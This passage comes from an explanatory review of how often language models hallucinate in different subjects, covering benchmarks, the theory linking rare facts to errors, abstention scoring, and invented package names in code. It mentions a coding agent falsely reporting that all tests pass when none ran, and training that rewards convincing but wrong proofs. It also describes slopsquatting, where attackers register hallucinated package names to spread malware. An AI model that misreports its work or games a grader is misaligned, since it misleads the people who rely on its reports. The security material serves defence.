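The topics are also small. Ren and colleagues' table of rates does not give their sizes, but an average topic would have about 17 conversations, or 33 replies. At that size, a rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and a rate of 17 percent has a margin of about 13 points. The difference between mathematics and emails is therefore probably real, but the order of the topics between 28 and 42 percent could easily be due to chance.

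The zero for "philosophy, definitions and legal concepts" is easy to misread because the topic's name is misleading. The group's distinctive words include "meaning", "life", "universe", "twins" and "offense", which suggests a few loosely related questions and hardly any law. On HalluHard's legal questions, even the best closed-book model had a hallucination rate of about a third.

Three people graded the replies in the first 200 conversations, with an agreement score of 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one person graded the rest. The graders used a broad definition of hallucination that included failing to answer the question. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamine and the chatbot described the drug instead, they marked the reply as a hallucination. About a third of the hallucinations conflicted with the user's input, and many people would call at least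 some of those failures to follow instructions.

Emails may have a low rate because they contain little to get wrong. A message that moves a meeting to Thursday uses details the user supplied, while a calculation has an exact answer and several steps that can fail. A low response-level rate for a topic can therefore mean that its replies contain few checkable statements, even if the model is no more reliable on each one. The study has no rate for programming to compare with the one for mathematics. Ren and colleagues left out code, along with stories, because they considered it difficult to grade objectively.

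### Which model leads in which subject

AA-Omniscience has separate domains for software engineering, law and health, but the coloured chart in the original paper ranks models within each domain and cannot show which domain is harder. Jackson and colleagues normalised the scores within each domain, so the best model gets the greenest cell and the worst gets the reddest. Suppose that scores run from −80 to −10 in health and from −40 to 20 in law. The top model in each domain would have the same shade of green, although the one in health gave more wrong answers than right ones.

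No model led everywhere in November 2025:

| Domain | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

Newer models have since overtaken these. The best overall index was 4.8 at the time, compared with 43 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The more lasting result is that a model's rank in one subject can differ from its overall rank. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

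In HalluHard, the ranking of two leading models also reverses between subjects. In coding, Opus 4.5 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but it had a higher rate in law, research and medicine. Someone choosing a model for legal work would therefore do better to compare the models' rates in law than their averages across subjects.

The domains are also broader or narrower than their names suggest. The software engineering domain consists of factual questions, such as which type of error JavaScript produces when a program uses the `delete` operator on `super.prop`. A model can know such facts and still write a program that does the wrong thing. Mathematics shares a domain with subjects such as chemistry and engineering, so a model could lead in that domain because it knows more about those other subjects.

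### Easy questions asked repeatedly

A model can also fail on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November, tested 18 models on 544 such prompts, some with pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark's 20 categories are skills, such as basic arithmetic, following formatting rules and physical common sense, rather than school or professional subjects.

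The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The researchers ran them repeatedly and compared what a model can do at least once with what it does every time. The top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts and solved every family at least once in four tries. They averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4 percent, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 points between the two measures.

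Even rare errors can produce such a gap. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will be right on four independent attempts in a row only about 89 percent of the time. Anyone who uses a model for thousands of similar small tasks is likely to see some failures, even in a subject where it looks nearly perfect.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. This is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it depends on how many prompts involved pictures. If 73 percent did, the error rate for vision would be no higher than for anything else. But Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text and symbols, which suggests a different kind of weakness.

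The scores probably exaggerate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd in such a capable model. Basic arithmetic has only 12 prompts in three families, too few for a useful rate. Many of the errors are mistakes in counting or perception, which Fan and colleagues would probably not call hallucinations.

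Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with recent successes, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students. Inferring a model's reliability in one kind of task from its performance in another is therefore risky, even when the second task is far harder for people.

### Programming and advanced mathematics

None of these studies measures programming and advanced mathematics in the same way. The 60 percent that Ren and colleagues report for mathematics is the share of replies with any error, mostly in elementary problems and from weak models. The 25.7 percent that HalluHard reports for coding is the share of replies in which a much stronger model invented a package, function or argument. These figures don't show that mathematics is more than twice as bad as coding, and neither involves a proof that a mathematician would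 find difficult.

A fairer comparison could begin with fabricated names, since programs name functions and proofs name theorems. The result would still depend on whether errors are counted per name or per program and proof. Suppose a model invents 2 percent of the names it uses in both subjects, and a typical program has 20 function calls while a typical proof cites four theorems. If the errors are independent, about 33 percent of the programs and 8 percent of the proofs would contain an invented name, even though the model is equally reliable on each name in both subjects.

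Counting reasoning errors as well would require running the programs on test cases and having experts or a proof checker examine the proofs. Even then, it would be hard to match tasks by difficulty, because there is no obvious way to decide which program is as hard as a given theorem.

The evidence for other pairs of subjects is better, though still limited. On HalluHard's questions, models from late 2025 consistently made far fewer unsupported claims in law than in research or medicine. They also seem to have invented names in code much less often than they gave faulty references in research. It is less clear whether either gap comes from the subject itself or from how well known the material in the questions was.

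## Why errors gather where documentation is thin

Language models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, but they can easily invent one for a person whose date of birth appeared only once in the training text, in an obituary. Both are the same kind of fact, but Einstein's birthday appears there far more often. A subject made up largely of niche facts, which are true but rarely appear in the training text, should have a high hallucination rate. Three other causes could also make hallucination rates differ between subjects: whether developers can check answers automatically during training, how much detail questions require, and how fast the facts change.

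### Recognising true statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues make the main theoretical argument that rarity leads to errors. In it, they show that if a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, is bad at recognising true statements, it must also produce false ones, at or above a minimum rate that can be calculated.

If 1,000 people each have one of 365 possible birthdays, there are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones. In a recognition test, half the items are true statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are false statements drawn at random. The model can take this test without extra training because it already assigns a probability to every statement. It "accepts" a statement if that probability is above 1/364,000.

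Suppose the model accepts 10 percent of the false statements. Each of these 36,400 statements has a probability above 1/364,000, so their combined probability is above 10 percent. This means more than one in ten of the birthday statements the model writes will be false.

Suppose it also rejects true statements that make up 30 percent of the training examples. Here we must assume the model is calibrated, meaning that rejected statements are as common in its output as in the training text. They then make up 30 percent of its output. The true ones can account for at most 1,000/364,000, or 0.3 percent, of the output, so at least 29.7 percent of it is false. Adding the first group brings the error rate to at least 39.7 percent.

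The general formula is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The misclassification rate in the example is 20 percent, the average of 10 and 30, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements as a group too much or too little probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, which is what pretraining optimizes for. Post-training can make calibration worse, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

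### Facts that appear only once

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because nothing else about a person reveals it. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. It gives 200 people's birthdays once each and another 160 people's five times each. The share of statements that are the only mention of their fact, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. (It is a share of statements. As a share of people it would be 200 out of 360, or 56 percent.)

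Those 200 statements can be used to estimate how much the text leaves out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Removing one of the 1,000 statements at random has a 20 percent chance of removing the only mention of a person's birthday, which the other 999 can't help recover. A new statement from the same source is in roughly the same position, so about 20 percent of new statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. If users ask about people in the same proportions, the model has to guess about 20 percent of the time, and a guess is right once in 365 times. Its error rate is therefore about 20 percent, or higher if it also forgets some of what it read.

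A model that answered "I don't know" for every unfamiliar name would avoid these errors, but it would predict the training text badly and no longer be calibrated, because that text does give dates for people like these. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect, in which a calibrated model spreads probability over candidates it has not observed.

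The model may still be right about those 200 people, because it may have memorised the facts about all of them. The errors fall on people who don't appear in its training data.

For N training statements about birthdays, the formal bound is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for chance. At N = 1,000 it is about 2.4, larger than any possible error rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the example above only illustrates the idea. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the term shrinks to 0.015, and the theorem guarantees that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 18 percent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate can be as low as roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

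The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. (Real text does, which should make things worse.)
- The facts are arbitrary, and each has a single standard wording.
- Users ask about things as often as the training text mentions them.
- The model is calibrated and answers closed-book.

The third assumption probably fails most often. People may well ask a chatbot about things they could not easily find elsewhere, which would make the error rate higher than the singleton rate suggests. The bound also builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of that theorem gives no guarantee once the training collection is large relative to the number of unseen facts, unless one adds an assumption about how probable individual facts are.

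Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, since a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer what it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the correct answer to each input so that it differs from the corresponding model's reply. Every model is then wrong on at least one input, but "I don't know" would also count as wrong. The proof also gives no reason to expect more errors in one subject than in another.

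### Changing the frequency of facts on purpose

Comparisons between real subjects can't isolate the effect of rarity, because subjects such as law and medicine differ in many other ways. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) kept the subject fixed and varied only how often facts appeared. They trained very simple models on samples of 10,000 facts about films from the database IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models choose each item based only on the one before it, so they can attach the wrong director to a real film.

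As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose almost in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The rate was lower than the share of facts seen once because the models also became less calibrated as that share grew, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns found that the slope varied a good deal with the type of model and data, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that hallucination increases with rarity than it is for any formula that converts rarity into an error rate.

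They also fine-tuned transformer models, the type behind modern chatbots, on short biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about what it has learned, cut hallucination by up to 40 percent. The reduction was statistically clear in six of eight set-ups. This is the strongest evidence that rarity causes hallucination, although the models were far simpler or more narrowly trained than a commercial chatbot.

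### Facts that follow from rules

Rarity matters much less when a rule determines the answer. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model must observe, and systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. A model that has learned to add can work out 48,317 + 26,594 even if the sum appears nowhere in its training text.

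Errors on systematic facts usually have a different cause, which Kalai and colleagues call a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" although the counting rule is simple and the word is not obscure. One difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the right answer by spelling the word out letter by letter, but it could not have worked out an unpublished birthday by reasoning.

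Mathematics and programming both mix facts that follow from rules with arbitrary ones. Whether a lemma is true follows from rules, but its number in a particular paper is arbitrary. Similarly, the logic of a loop follows rules, but a library's developers chose its function names. The subject alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has to memorise.

### Why a gap in knowledge becomes a wrong answer

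A model that doesn't know a fact hallucinates only if it answers anyway. Tests that give no credit for abstention encourage guessing in every subject, but guessing produces more errors where the model knows less. Suppose a model guesses on 80 percent of the questions it can't answer, and its guesses are nearly always wrong. If it knows 90 percent of the answers in one subject and 50 percent in another, it gives about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions in the first and 40 in the second.

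The calculation for a one-point penalty in the first section extends to any penalty. If a wrong answer costs L points and the other scores stay the same, a model with a probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

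A penalty of 1 point therefore corresponds to t = 0.5, a penalty of 3 to t = 0.75, and a penalty of 9 to t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.) Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust. In the later version of their paper, they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

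Smaller models may not respond to the stated threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The rate was already so high that it had little room to rise, but it also fell at higher thresholds without the line.

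These models responded much more to the wording than to the stakes. A user who tells a model to answer only when it is 90 percent sure shouldn't assume that its answers will be right 90 percent of the time, especially in a subject that its training data barely covers.

### Niche facts and invented ones

The film experiment used models built for the purpose. Fan and colleagues tested whether the subject itself matters for commercial and open chatbots, in a small experiment separate from the main HalluHard benchmark. They wrote 350 short questions in five fields: arts, geography, history, research and science. In geography, history and science, they asked 50 questions each about extremely obscure or invented things, such as the elevation of the non-existent Mount Everbriar.

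The arts and research questions covered niche and invented items separately, with 50 questions of each kind. The niche items were works by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another was about the gallery representing "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an artwork that doesn't exist. Both kinds of question used the same templates.

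Fan and colleagues found no sign that hallucination depended on the field. But models were much more likely to guess about niche items than about invented ones, on which they more often abstained. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure work leaves enough trace in the training text for a model to recognise its name but not to supply its dimensions, and that a guess then has some chance of being right.

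This result supports rarity over subject as the explanation for errors, since the gaps between fields largely disappeared once all the questions were obscure. But with only 50 questions per group, the difference between two fields for one model has a margin of error of up to 20 points either way, so the test could have missed moderate differences. The test also covered only obscure and invented facts, so it doesn't show how much worse models do on obscure facts than on well-known ones.

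*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) seems at first to contradict this result, because it concludes that models treat non-existent concepts much like rare ones. The benchmark contains 62,411 invented terms and names made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry". Jung and Gonen discarded any candidate that appeared in Dolma, an open collection of about 2.6 trillion tokens of training text. For comparison, they chose real concepts that were rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) or common (at least 500).

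Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with the rate on rare concepts, but at only 0.306 with the rate on common ones. A correlation measures whether two rates rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If three models abstained on 90, 70 and 50 percent of invented items and on 60, 40 and 20 percent of rare ones, the correlation would be perfect, yet every model would guess more on the rare items. Both findings can therefore be true. The tests also used different models, and most of those in PhantomBench are small and open. In addition, a model that answers may be right about a rare concept but is always wrong about an invented one.

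PhantomBench is thus useful for finding models that tend to answer when they know little, but its rates don't estimate how often those models are wrong about real niche facts. A model that spots invented names may still make errors about obscure real ones. Web search can widen this difference between invented and real names. Jung and Gonen noticed that a search for an invented term often finds nothing, which prompts the model to abstain, while a search for a rare real term may return a few weak matches.

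### Knowing a topic without knowing its details

A model can describe something correctly in general and still get the details wrong. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked the general description and the details separately in 25 models. They picked random entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked each model for a short overview that included three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. Software compared the overview with a description of the entry and, if they matched, checked the three details.

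Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in 54.75 percent of their attempted answers, compared with 11.91 percent for the larger commercial models. The gap was smaller for errors of detail: about 52 percent of details were wrong for the smaller models and about 27 percent for the larger ones. Among the larger models' replies whose details were checked, about 40 percent had exactly one wrong detail. Such a reply can be more misleading than one that is wrong throughout, because the correct overview gives the reader a reason to trust it.

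The absolute figures call for some caution. Robertson and colleagues counted details missing from a reply as wrong, but an omission is not a hallucination. Their software also agreed with human graders only 79 percent of the time on whether the reply was about the right topic, and 88 percent of the time on details. Both problems apply to small and large models alike, so the slower fall in errors of detail is probably real.

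Robertson and colleagues note that an album's artist is usually better documented than its record label. A question about the label is more detailed, but it also concerns a rarer fact, so their results can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of rarity. Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why content failures outnumber reference failures. A paper's title appears in many reference lists, while its exact findings may appear only in the full text.

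PhantomBench gives better evidence that the form of a question matters independently of documentation, because none of its invented concepts are documented. The table shows how often Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain on a subset of these concepts.

| Question about an invented term | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 6% |
| When did it originate? | 14% |
| Where was it discovered? | 27% |
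| What does it mean? | 42% |

The question about meaning was the least specific of the four, yet it drew the most invented answers. Jung and Gonen suggest that answering is easier for models when many different replies would sound plausible. Three of the questions also presuppose that the term exists. Risky questions therefore include detailed ones about real but thinly documented things and loose ones about things that may not exist. Asking first whether the thing exists takes little effort, although 6 percent of the replies to that question were also wrong.

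### Whether training could check the answers

Developers train many reasoning models by setting them problems, checking the answers automatically and reinforcing the replies that pass. Software can test code by running it, and can check a short final answer to a mathematics problem against a key. A proof in prose usually has no such check, so a person or a judge model has to read it. Kalai and colleagues note that a judge model can occasionally accept an incorrect bluff. Training with such a judge could reward proofs for being convincing rather than correct.

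Automatic feedback during training could explain part of the contrast between programming and advanced mathematics, but the evidence is indirect. DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters fits the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable problems improves step-by-step work, though R1 may differ from DeepSeek-V3 in other ways. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same text, give only one automatic feedback, and compare their errors on equally rare material.

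Rarity seems to explain some error patterns within programming better than automatic checking does. In HalluHard, invented function calls outnumbered invented packages and imports. All three make a program fail when the line runs, so automatic checking does not obviously explain the difference. Fan and colleagues suggest the same cause as for research papers: function names appear often online, but detailed descriptions of how the functions behave are rarer.

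Programming languages show a similar pattern. Tests can check code in Python, Scala, R and Elixir equally well, but Python, the most widely used of the four, had the lowest hallucination rate in 13 of the 15 closed-book cases and tied for the lowest in another. Model developers may also include more Python exercises in training, so this comparison does not fully separate the two causes. The gap was small for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 20 percent in Python and 23 percent in Elixir, a difference well within the margin of error.

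Automatic checking may even increase guessing, because a model rewarded only for right final answers gets no credit for abstaining. Jung and Gonen found that the reasoning models they tested often explained invented terms as if they were real. GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, explained 55 percent of them, although it wrongly accepted only 4 percent when asked whether they existed. But reasoning training has no consistent effect on how models handle what they don't know. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning on than off, especially on niche items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

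### Facts that change

A fact that has changed recently creates a different problem, because the outdated version may be common in the training text. If a software library renamed a function last month, thousands of older tutorials still use the old name. The model may then give the old name consistently rather than guess differently each time, so agreement among repeated answers would be misleading.

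Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, so its knowledge was already more than ten months out of date at release. This gap should cause more errors in a subject that changes monthly than in one that changes once a decade.

There is little evidence on how much outdated knowledge contributes to the gaps between subjects. Mohsin and colleagues list "temporal decay" among the causes of hallucination and put staleness at more than 50 percent after six months, but the figure appears only in a diagram that doesn't specify which facts it covers. The other studies mostly avoid the issue. HalluHard's research papers and medical guidelines all date from 2023 or earlier, so recent discoveries can't explain the high hallucination rates in those subjects.

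### Estimating a subject's risk before testing

The best starting point is a sample of perhaps 50 questions that people actually ask in the subject. These can be divided into questions whose answers follow from a rule and questions whose answers have to be looked up. For the second group, one can count the independent documents that state each fact. Infini-gram, a free search tool that Jung and Gonen used, counts exact matches in the Dolma corpus, and their limits of 15 and 500 matches are convenient dividing lines. The search should cover the fact itself as well as the name, since a famous album may have an obscure record label. Copies of one document should count once.

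Suppose 30 of the 50 questions require looking up a fact, and 12 of those facts appear in no more than one document. The model then probably lacks the answers to up to about 24 percent of the 50 questions. If it abstains on half of those, its expected error rate from this cause is about 12 percent. This estimate is too rough to replace a test, especially since outsiders can't search the collections that commercial models train on, but it can show which of two subjects needs more checking.

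| Question | How to find the answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which pandas function reads a JSON file? | Look it up; many documents | Low |
| What arguments does a function in a little-used package take? | Look it up; few documents | Invented argument |
| What is the new name of a function renamed last month? | Look it up; mostly outdated documents | Old name given with confidence |
| What is the derivative of x³ sin x? | Apply well-known rules | Slip in the working |
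| Which theorem in a paper with six citations gives a certain bound? | Look it up; perhaps one document | Invented theorem or wrong number |
| Is a newly proposed lemma true? | Construct a proof or counterexample | False proof |

No document contains the answer to the last question, so a count of documents would mark it as very risky, but a strong model may prove the lemma correctly. A model may also know every theorem it needs and still make a wrong step. For proofs, the amount of documentation mainly helps predict invented theorems and citations. Estimating the rate of reasoning errors requires checking the arguments.

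## Programming: what models invent and how to check it

Unlike an invented lemma, many programming errors show up when the code is run. Others never produce an error message, and an invented package name can even start to work if someone registers a package under it. The table sorts the errors by how they show up. Its last row covers coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own.

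| Error | Example | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Package that does not exist | `npm install @opentelemetry/auto` | Installation fails, unless someone has registered the name |
| Import or function that does not exist | `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | The program stops at that line |
| Invented argument | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | The program stops at that line |
| Call valid only in another version | `df.append(row)` in pandas 2 | The code works on one computer and fails on another |
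| Code that runs but does the wrong thing | Sorting prices as if they were words | The output is wrong |
| False report by an agent | "All tests pass" when no test ran | Only the logs or a rerun reveal it |

### Packages that do not exist

A package is a bundle of code that programmers install from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 conference paper by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, measured how often models name packages that don't exist, using 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which repeated the study on newer models, gives the original averages as 5.2 percent of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. Socket, a software security company, reports that some of the 16 models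 invented more packages than they named correctly when the temperature was high.

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) is another early study, and HalluHard's coding questions follow its design. Its main result is that the hallucination rate depends on the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the request is, according to the summary by Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*.

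To repeat the study, Churilov gave the original 39,969 prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He took one reply per prompt, extracted the package names from install commands and import statements, and looked up each doubtful name in the live registries. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of package mentions that were invented.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both | Replies with an invented package |
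|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 2.2% |

The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now has a rate in the same range as the commercial models. But the commercial models have barely improved, because the best model of 2024 already had a rate of 3.6 percent. Stronger models have come out since Churilov ran his test in April, and he didn't let these five search a registry, which agents can often do.

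The rate per reply is lower than the rate per mention, the reverse of the pattern in long factual answers, because many replies name no package. Claude Haiku 4.5's 39,969 replies contained only about 30,000 package mentions. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per reply, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts.

The type of question mattered about as much as the language. The five models together invented 2 to 3 percent of the packages they named when answering questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help, and about 5 percent when answering questions written by a language model. Churilov suggests that the model-written questions differ more from the models' training data.

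Python's higher rate is harder to explain, because Spracklen and colleagues had found JavaScript worse. Churilov tentatively suggests that Python package names follow less regular patterns and often differ from the names programs import. For example, a program imports the PyYAML package with `import yaml`.

That mismatch also misleads researchers. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct import names as inventions, and the corrections he published in November lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Articles written before then quote the uncorrected range of 4.62 to 6.10 percent. Djire and colleagues describe a similar mistake, counting modules that come with the language, such as Python's `math`, as inventions because no registry lists them. In their tests, this raised the measured rate for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked his own data for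 this mistake and found no cases of it.

Djire and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the rate in eight small open models, each in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Supplying the model with registry data helped in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. A method can appear to work because the model recommends fewer packages, so they also measured how many of the recommendations were relevant to the task. Making the model always pick the most probable next token was the simplest change, and it gave the best average balance between a low rate and relevant recommendations.

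The same models' hallucination rates rose by as much as 45 percentage points when the prompt itself contained an invented package name, and reached 81 to 95 percent in Ruby. A programmer who half remembers a package name and asks for code that uses it may therefore get a confident answer built on a package that never existed.

### When someone registers an invented name

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names it invents and publish malicious packages under those names. If the model later suggests one of these packages in answer to a similar question and the programmer installs it, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Churilov's tests of five models cost about $1,160 in total fees, which gives an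 idea of what an attacker would spend.

The attack works only if models repeatedly invent the same names, and they do. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. Those are fewer than 5 percent of the 2,282 different invented names he found, but they account for about 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registers one of them can reach users of several companies' models at once. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character. According to Socket, only 13 percent of all the invented names in the original study were that close.

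In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, registered `react-codeshift` on npm as a harmless demonstration of how widely an invented package name can spread. The name blends two real packages, `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`, and coding agents kept writing it into programs. Within weeks, 237 GitHub repositories had automatically downloaded it, according to the news article *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies") (張, 2026). In July, researchers used invented names to make popular AI assistants run an attacker's code, according to *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026).

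How often criminals do this is less clear. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of his 2,282 names, roughly 1 percent, within about six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, but researchers may have registered others to protect the names. He also accidentally published his list of shared names, and people registered those no faster than the rest, although the sample was too small to reveal anything but a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

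Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, describes a campaign in which attackers published almost 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. Her evidence for a link with AI is that the package names resemble the plausible names that models invent, which doesn't prove that the attackers took them from a model.

Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, shows why it is not enough to follow the usual advice and confirm that a package exists before installing it. He looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and had its last release in November 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

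A useful lookup therefore means reading the registry page to see what the package does, when it first appeared, who maintains it and whether it links to source code. This check has to come before anyone tries the package, because the packages Loupia describes infect a computer as soon as a program imports them.

### Functions, arguments and less used languages

Invented packages are the best-measured error in programming but probably not the most common one. Invented functions were more common in HalluHard, and checking a package registry would not have caught them. The table shows the percentage of the benchmark's coding replies that contained at least one invented item of any kind, by programming language, for some of the models.

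| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 28.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 34.7 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 22.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 11.3 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 48.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 59.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
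| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 22.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |

Based on GPT-5, Fan and colleagues report that reasoning reduced hallucination in every language except Python. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, but DeepSeek's reasoning version did worse in all four languages.

The evidence for the Python exception is also weak. If the questions are evenly divided, each figure is based on about 150 replies, and the increases of 6 and 7 points in the two GPT models each have a margin of error of about 10 points. If the effect is real, longer answers could be one cause. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models gave longer and more detailed answers in law, and a longer program has more places for an invented call. These models already made fewer errors in Python, so reasoning might not correct enough of them to offset the errors added by longer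 programs.

Web search roughly halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rates but didn't reduce Opus's. A programmer shouldn't assume that a model has looked up a function just because it has access to web search.

Fan and colleagues attribute the fall in hallucination rates over later turns of HalluHard's coding conversations to narrowing requests, which go from building something broad to fixing one function or handling one special case. A reply about one function probably also contains fewer imports and calls, so the rate per reply could fall even if the model were no more reliable on each import or call. Either way, the first long reply deserves the closest check.

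A model that rarely invents packages may still invent functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented packages per mention in Churilov's study, slightly below the larger Sonnet 4.6. But on HalluHard's Python questions, Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 52 percent, compared with 33 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

### Old versions and rare libraries

For years, `df.append(row)` was the usual way to add a row to a table in pandas, but the library's developers removed it in version 2.0, in 2023. A model that suggests it today is recommending a function that once existed but no longer works in most current installations. Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, a security research group, calls a related problem "version phantoms". 張 explains that models tend to choose outdated components that appear often in their training data over the latest release.

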